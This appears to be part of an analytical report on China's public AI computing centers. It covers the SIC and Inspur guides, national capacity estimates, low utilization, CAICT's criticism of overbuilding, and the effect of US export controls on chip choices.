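Haibao News' *Shandong's Intelligent Computing Power Industry Exceeded 70 Billion Yuan* (2025) reported that an Inspur project covered all eight national hubs, with a total of about 10 EFLOPS. An even split would give each hub 1.25 EFLOPS, or roughly 12 times Ningbo's capacity. *算得快更要用得好* (2025), a Huanqiu report on that year's national computing conference, put China's AI computing at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. The Inspur project would account for a little over 1% of that, if both figures use the same numerical precision.

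The 10 EFLOPS figure needs confirmation from Inspur. The article appeared on a website that promotes investment in Shandong, Inspur's home province, and cites no company document. It doesn't give the numerical precision, list the centers' locations or explain whether Inspur owns the centers or only supplied and built them. If the figure is roughly right, Inspur's business didn't depend on cities being chosen over the national hubs, because the hubs also needed servers.

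## How the guides were received and whether the centers are used

It is hard to tell how many cities built a center because of the guides. Huanqiu covered the first guide at its launch. In a February 2023 article in the national newspaper People's Daily, Gu quoted Shan as saying that the centers "adapt to the needs of the industry" and supply computing power in a better and newer way. But the article mentions neither guide, so it could do little to publicize them.

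Few researchers or local governments clearly cite the guides. Some officials use similar language, but this is weak evidence that they drew on the guides. For example, Yinchuan's municipal government (2025) likened computing power to water, electricity and coal in *银川市算力产业发展规划*, much as the SIC and Inspur had. But the comparison is common in Chinese policy, and Yinchuan drew up its plan to support the Ningxia hub of East Data West Computing.

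Foreign analysts appear not to have discussed either guide by name. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an Australian critique of China's data-center boom in The Strategist, blames idle centers on East Data West Computing and competition between governments, and doesn't single out the SIC's advice.

### Two official definitions

Definitions are better evidence of influence than comparisons with electricity, because their wording is more specific. Beijing's municipal government published the chip-based definition in its glossary in 2022, in an annex that names no department. Anyone applying the definition only needs to look at the equipment.

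An official glossary from 2024 is much closer to SIC and Inspur's text. It describes a facility that is based on AI theory, uses an AI computing architecture and provides "computing, data and algorithm services" for AI applications, which are the same elements in the same order as in the 2020 definition. This glossary is also an unsigned annex, but its contents match a notice on new information infrastructure from MIIT and ten other central bodies, so they probably issued it.

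The drafters may have adapted the guide, or they may have used another document with the same phrases, which were common by then. The SIC and Inspur had called the centers "public" infrastructure, which supported public ownership, but the 2024 definition has only "a type of computing infrastructure." A center that Alibaba owns and runs for profit would fit the later definition more easily.

### A growth estimate that depends on use

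Gu reported, without naming a source, that cities' investment in 2021–2025 could "expand core AI industries by 2.9 to 3.4 times" if 80% of the centers' computing power was operational. This is the estimate most often linked to the second guide. Other accounts trace it to the SIC's 2023 guide, but its method and exact meaning are unconfirmed.

Gu's figure seems more likely to be a return on investment, with each yuan spent on a center leading to 2.9 to 3.4 yuan of growth in the industry. Gu may instead have meant that the whole industry would roughly triple. In 2020 the SIC and Inspur cited a forecast that China's core AI industry would be worth more than 160 billion yuan that year, so tripling would take it to about 500 billion. But a forecast for the whole industry should include how much the cities would spend, and Gu gave no amount.

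The 80% condition matters a great deal on that reading. Suppose a city spends 1 billion yuan, and suppose also that the gain rises and falls in proportion to use. At 80% use, the industry would grow by 2.9 to 3.4 billion yuan. At 30%, the gain would be only three-eighths as large:

2.9 × (30 ÷ 80) ≈ 1.1 billion yuan

3.4 × (30 ÷ 80) ≈ 1.3 billion yuan

The gain to industry would fall below the cost of the center once use dropped to somewhere between 24% and 28%. Even above that level, the city wouldn't necessarily recover its money, because some of the new sales would go to companies elsewhere and the city would collect only part of the rest in taxes and fees.

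Both the return-on-investment reading and the proportional scaling are assumptions, and the scaling could be wrong in either direction. If the SIC counted server makers as part of the core AI industry, buying the equipment would add to the industry's sales even if it were never used. The gain would then fall less than proportionally, though Inspur would benefit more from this than the city would. An almost empty center, however, might attract no AI firms, and then most of the expected gain would disappear.

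### How much of the capacity is working

The estimate also doesn't specify how to measure the 80%. The share of racks in use, which the Beijing glossary calls "utilization," includes racks full of idle servers. *双轮驱动人工智能产业加速发展*, a slide presentation by the Chinese network equipment maker H3C, puts this share at about 63% across the eight national hubs. That looks like progress since 2022, when less than half the racks in western centers were in use. But the figure doesn't measure how heavily the servers are used, and H3C's original source for it is unclear.

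Even a busy chip runs well below its rated speed because it waits for data from memory and for results from other chips. Engineers measure this with model FLOPS utilization, the arithmetic a training job performs per second divided by the amount the chips could perform in theory. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, surveyed the industry and found that 40–50% is considered fairly good.

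These losses multiply. Suppose a 100-PFLOPS center assigns its chips to customers 80% of the time, and the chips run at 45% of their rated speed during that time. On average it delivers 100 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 36 PFLOPS. The 80% in the growth estimate almost certainly refers to the share of capacity assigned to customers, since even good training clusters run well below 80% of their rated speed.

News coverage suggests much lower use at many sites. In July 2025, TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* reported that many Chinese data centers were running at only 20–30% of capacity and that centers backed by local governments had high running costs. If AI centers were used at the same rate, the resulting growth would be unlikely to match a city's investment. But the article is largely about spare CPU power, so the figure may describe ordinary data centers better than those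 with AI chips.

| Measure | Place | Reported level |
|---|---|---|
| Share of racks in use | Eight national hubs | About 63% (H3C) |
| Share of capacity in use, method unclear | Many data centers of various kinds | 20–30% (TechRadar) |
| Computing use, method unclear | Ningbo's AI center | Over 80% (CAICT) |
| Share of theoretical speed during training | Well-run AI clusters | 40–50% (CAICT) |

Chinese media had earlier found that builders overestimated demand and lacked the skills to run complex AI work, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*. The Chinese outlet AI Technology Review reported idle servers and some closures, and complained that the market had "blindly advanced" construction. China was planning 50 intelligent computing centers by 2025, but by one estimate 70 new ones were already under construction.

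### Why local centers have trouble finding work

CAICT's criticism carries more weight than the press reports because the institute supports the building of AI centers and advises the government on it. In November 2025, its researchers singled out centers led by local governments or state investors and found that use varied widely, though they gave no national utilization rate. They attributed this variation partly to owners putting building ahead of operating, and they wanted future projects to start from known uses. They also urged governments to prevent a rush into low-quality, duplicate centers.

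Their account of AI training helps explain why a small center can suit most customers and still struggle to fill its machines. About 90% of training projects adapt existing models for an industry or a company, and a 100-PFLOPS center can handle these if the models are small enough. But pretraining, the first stage of creating a large model, uses 90–99% of all the computation that goes into training it, so a small center misses most of the computation. CAICT's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI pretrained on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 100 days.

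The main users of AI computing also differ from the customers the SIC and Inspur planned for. They expected manufacturing to have the most urgent need for computing of any traditional industry. According to figures CAICT took from a market research firm, internet companies account for 53% of AI computing use, government for 9% and manufacturing for 4%. The largest internet companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, build their own clusters, so much of the internet industry's demand never reaches cities' public centers.

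Some small centers are nonetheless heavily used. CAICT reports that Ningbo's center has had a utilization rate above 80% since it opened in January 2023, with over 40 client organizations and more than 10,000 completed jobs. That would meet the condition in the growth estimate if Ningbo's operators and the SIC measure use in the same way. A center in Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, passed 80% within three months of going online, running language models for tourism, schools, medicine and local government.

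CAICT chose these cases as models, so they are probably better than average. Its data on Wuxi, near Shanghai, is less flattering. A platform there sells computing from 20 centers with a combined 3,555 PFLOPS, more than 35 times Ningbo's capacity. The platform had served 17 companies, for a total of about 24 million yuan. It has not yet brought the centers many new customers, though they may have plenty of others who don't use it.

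### Did the guides encourage overbuilding?

In 2020, the SIC and Inspur warned cities against "blind" investment. Their advice to establish demand first was sound, and there would probably be fewer idle machines if every city had followed it. Local officials also had their own reasons to build, including competition with neighboring cities and a national policy that favored new infrastructure.

The rest of the guide made the advice harder to follow. The SIC and Inspur describe 11 uses of AI and support most of them with market forecasts, but a city cannot work out from these forecasts how many PFLOPS it will need. For example, they cite a prediction that China's market for unstaffed shops would grow 18-fold between 2017 and 2025, but do not estimate how much computing such a shop would use or how much of it a public center would supply. They also do not set a minimum level of use that a city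 should expect before it builds, or explain what to do with a center that attracts too few customers.

Shanghai has since applied the same principle more strictly. In its January 2025 building guidelines, the city's Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization required applicants to strengthen their feasibility studies and justify a center's size, location, functions and intended customers.

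Demand for AI computing has also grown much faster than a reader in 2020 could have expected. The first guide appeared two years before ChatGPT. IDC's *2023-2024年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* called 2023 a turning point, when large models and generative AI began to drive sales of AI servers. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), a study of the economics of computing power, found a widening gap between supply and demand. By April 2026, CAICT was describing demand for AI computing as growing exponentially.

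AI computing can be in short supply even while some machines sit idle. A company that needs 10,000 fast, closely connected chips can't meet that need with 50 half-empty centers that have 200 older chips each. China as a whole may also be short of AI computing even if some cities have too much. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing and China roughly 15%. So the growth in demand since 2020 supports the view of SIC and Inspur that China would need much more AI computing, but it doesn't show that any particular center was worth building.

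### The forecast from IDC and Inspur

IDC and Inspur predicted much of the expansion in their annual assessments. They put China's AI computing capacity at 155.2 EFLOPS in 2021 and expected it to reach 1,271.4 EFLOPS by 2026. That implies growth of 52.3% a year, the same rate Gu quoted in People's Daily.

The forecast turned out to be too low. With steady growth, it implied about 548 EFLOPS in 2024 and 835 in 2025. In a later edition, reported by Gu (2025), IDC and Inspur put the 2024 total at 725.3 EFLOPS, about a third higher, and forecast 1,037.3 for 2025. According to Tao, IDC expects 2,782 EFLOPS by 2028. Steady growth toward that figure would bring the total to about 1,440 in 2026, some 13% above the original forecast.

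The official count was 788 EFLOPS at half precision in June 2025. This falls between IDC's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so the two counts now roughly agree, though they differed widely in 2023.

However, these figures measure installed capacity, which includes any idle servers. Faster growth than expected could reflect strong demand, excessive building or both. Inspur had a commercial motive to forecast high, but this forecast was too low.

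### Export controls and the choice of chips

The SIC and Inspur wrote the first guide when Chinese buyers could order Nvidia's best processors. They preferred GPUs for training and gave Nvidia's NVLink as an example of a fast connection between chips, but they did not discuss what a city should do if it could no longer buy the chips.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the rules to slower versions that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In March 2023, two months after the second guide came out, the department also placed Inspur Group on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a license to send the company American technology. It added several Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025. The US government has changed the rules for particular Nvidia chips more than once since then, which makes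 it hard for a city to plan around them.

Chinese buyers have moved toward domestic chips. CAICT reports that domestic products rose from 15% of China's AI accelerator market in 2023 to 30% in 2024, when Chinese suppliers shipped more than 820,000 of the roughly 2.7 million sold. The timing is consistent with export controls having an effect, but better Chinese chips and official pressure to buy them probably contributed too.

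Shanghai wants to reverse that balance. The city's economy and informatization commission issued a plan for AI cloud services in March 2025, *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见*, which set a target of 200 EFLOPS by 2027, with more than 70% from "independent and controllable" sources. This term generally means technology that foreign governments can't cut off. Shanghai would need more than 140 EFLOPS from these sources, which exceeds the city's total from all sources in July 2025.

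Manufacturers have tried to make up for slower individual chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's Ascend 384 system, for instance, links 384 processors so they can read one another's memory directly. According to CAICT, this gives 15 times the usual bandwidth between machines.

Software is a harder problem for a small center. Developers have written most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and must adapt them to run on CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies this mismatch as a key obstacle to selling idle capacity through a national network. The SIC and Inspur's advice to support several kinds of chip made cities less dependent on Nvidia, but a center with several incompatible systems can have free machines that a waiting customer can't use.

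Engineers can adapt the programs if someone pays for the work. CAICT describes how ZTE and a power-grid company moved more than 140 models to a cluster of about 1,000 Chinese chips and matched the accuracy they had achieved on Nvidia chips. A grid company can spread the cost of this work over years of its own use, but a city center might have to do the same work for dozens of small customers, any of whom could leave after a single job.
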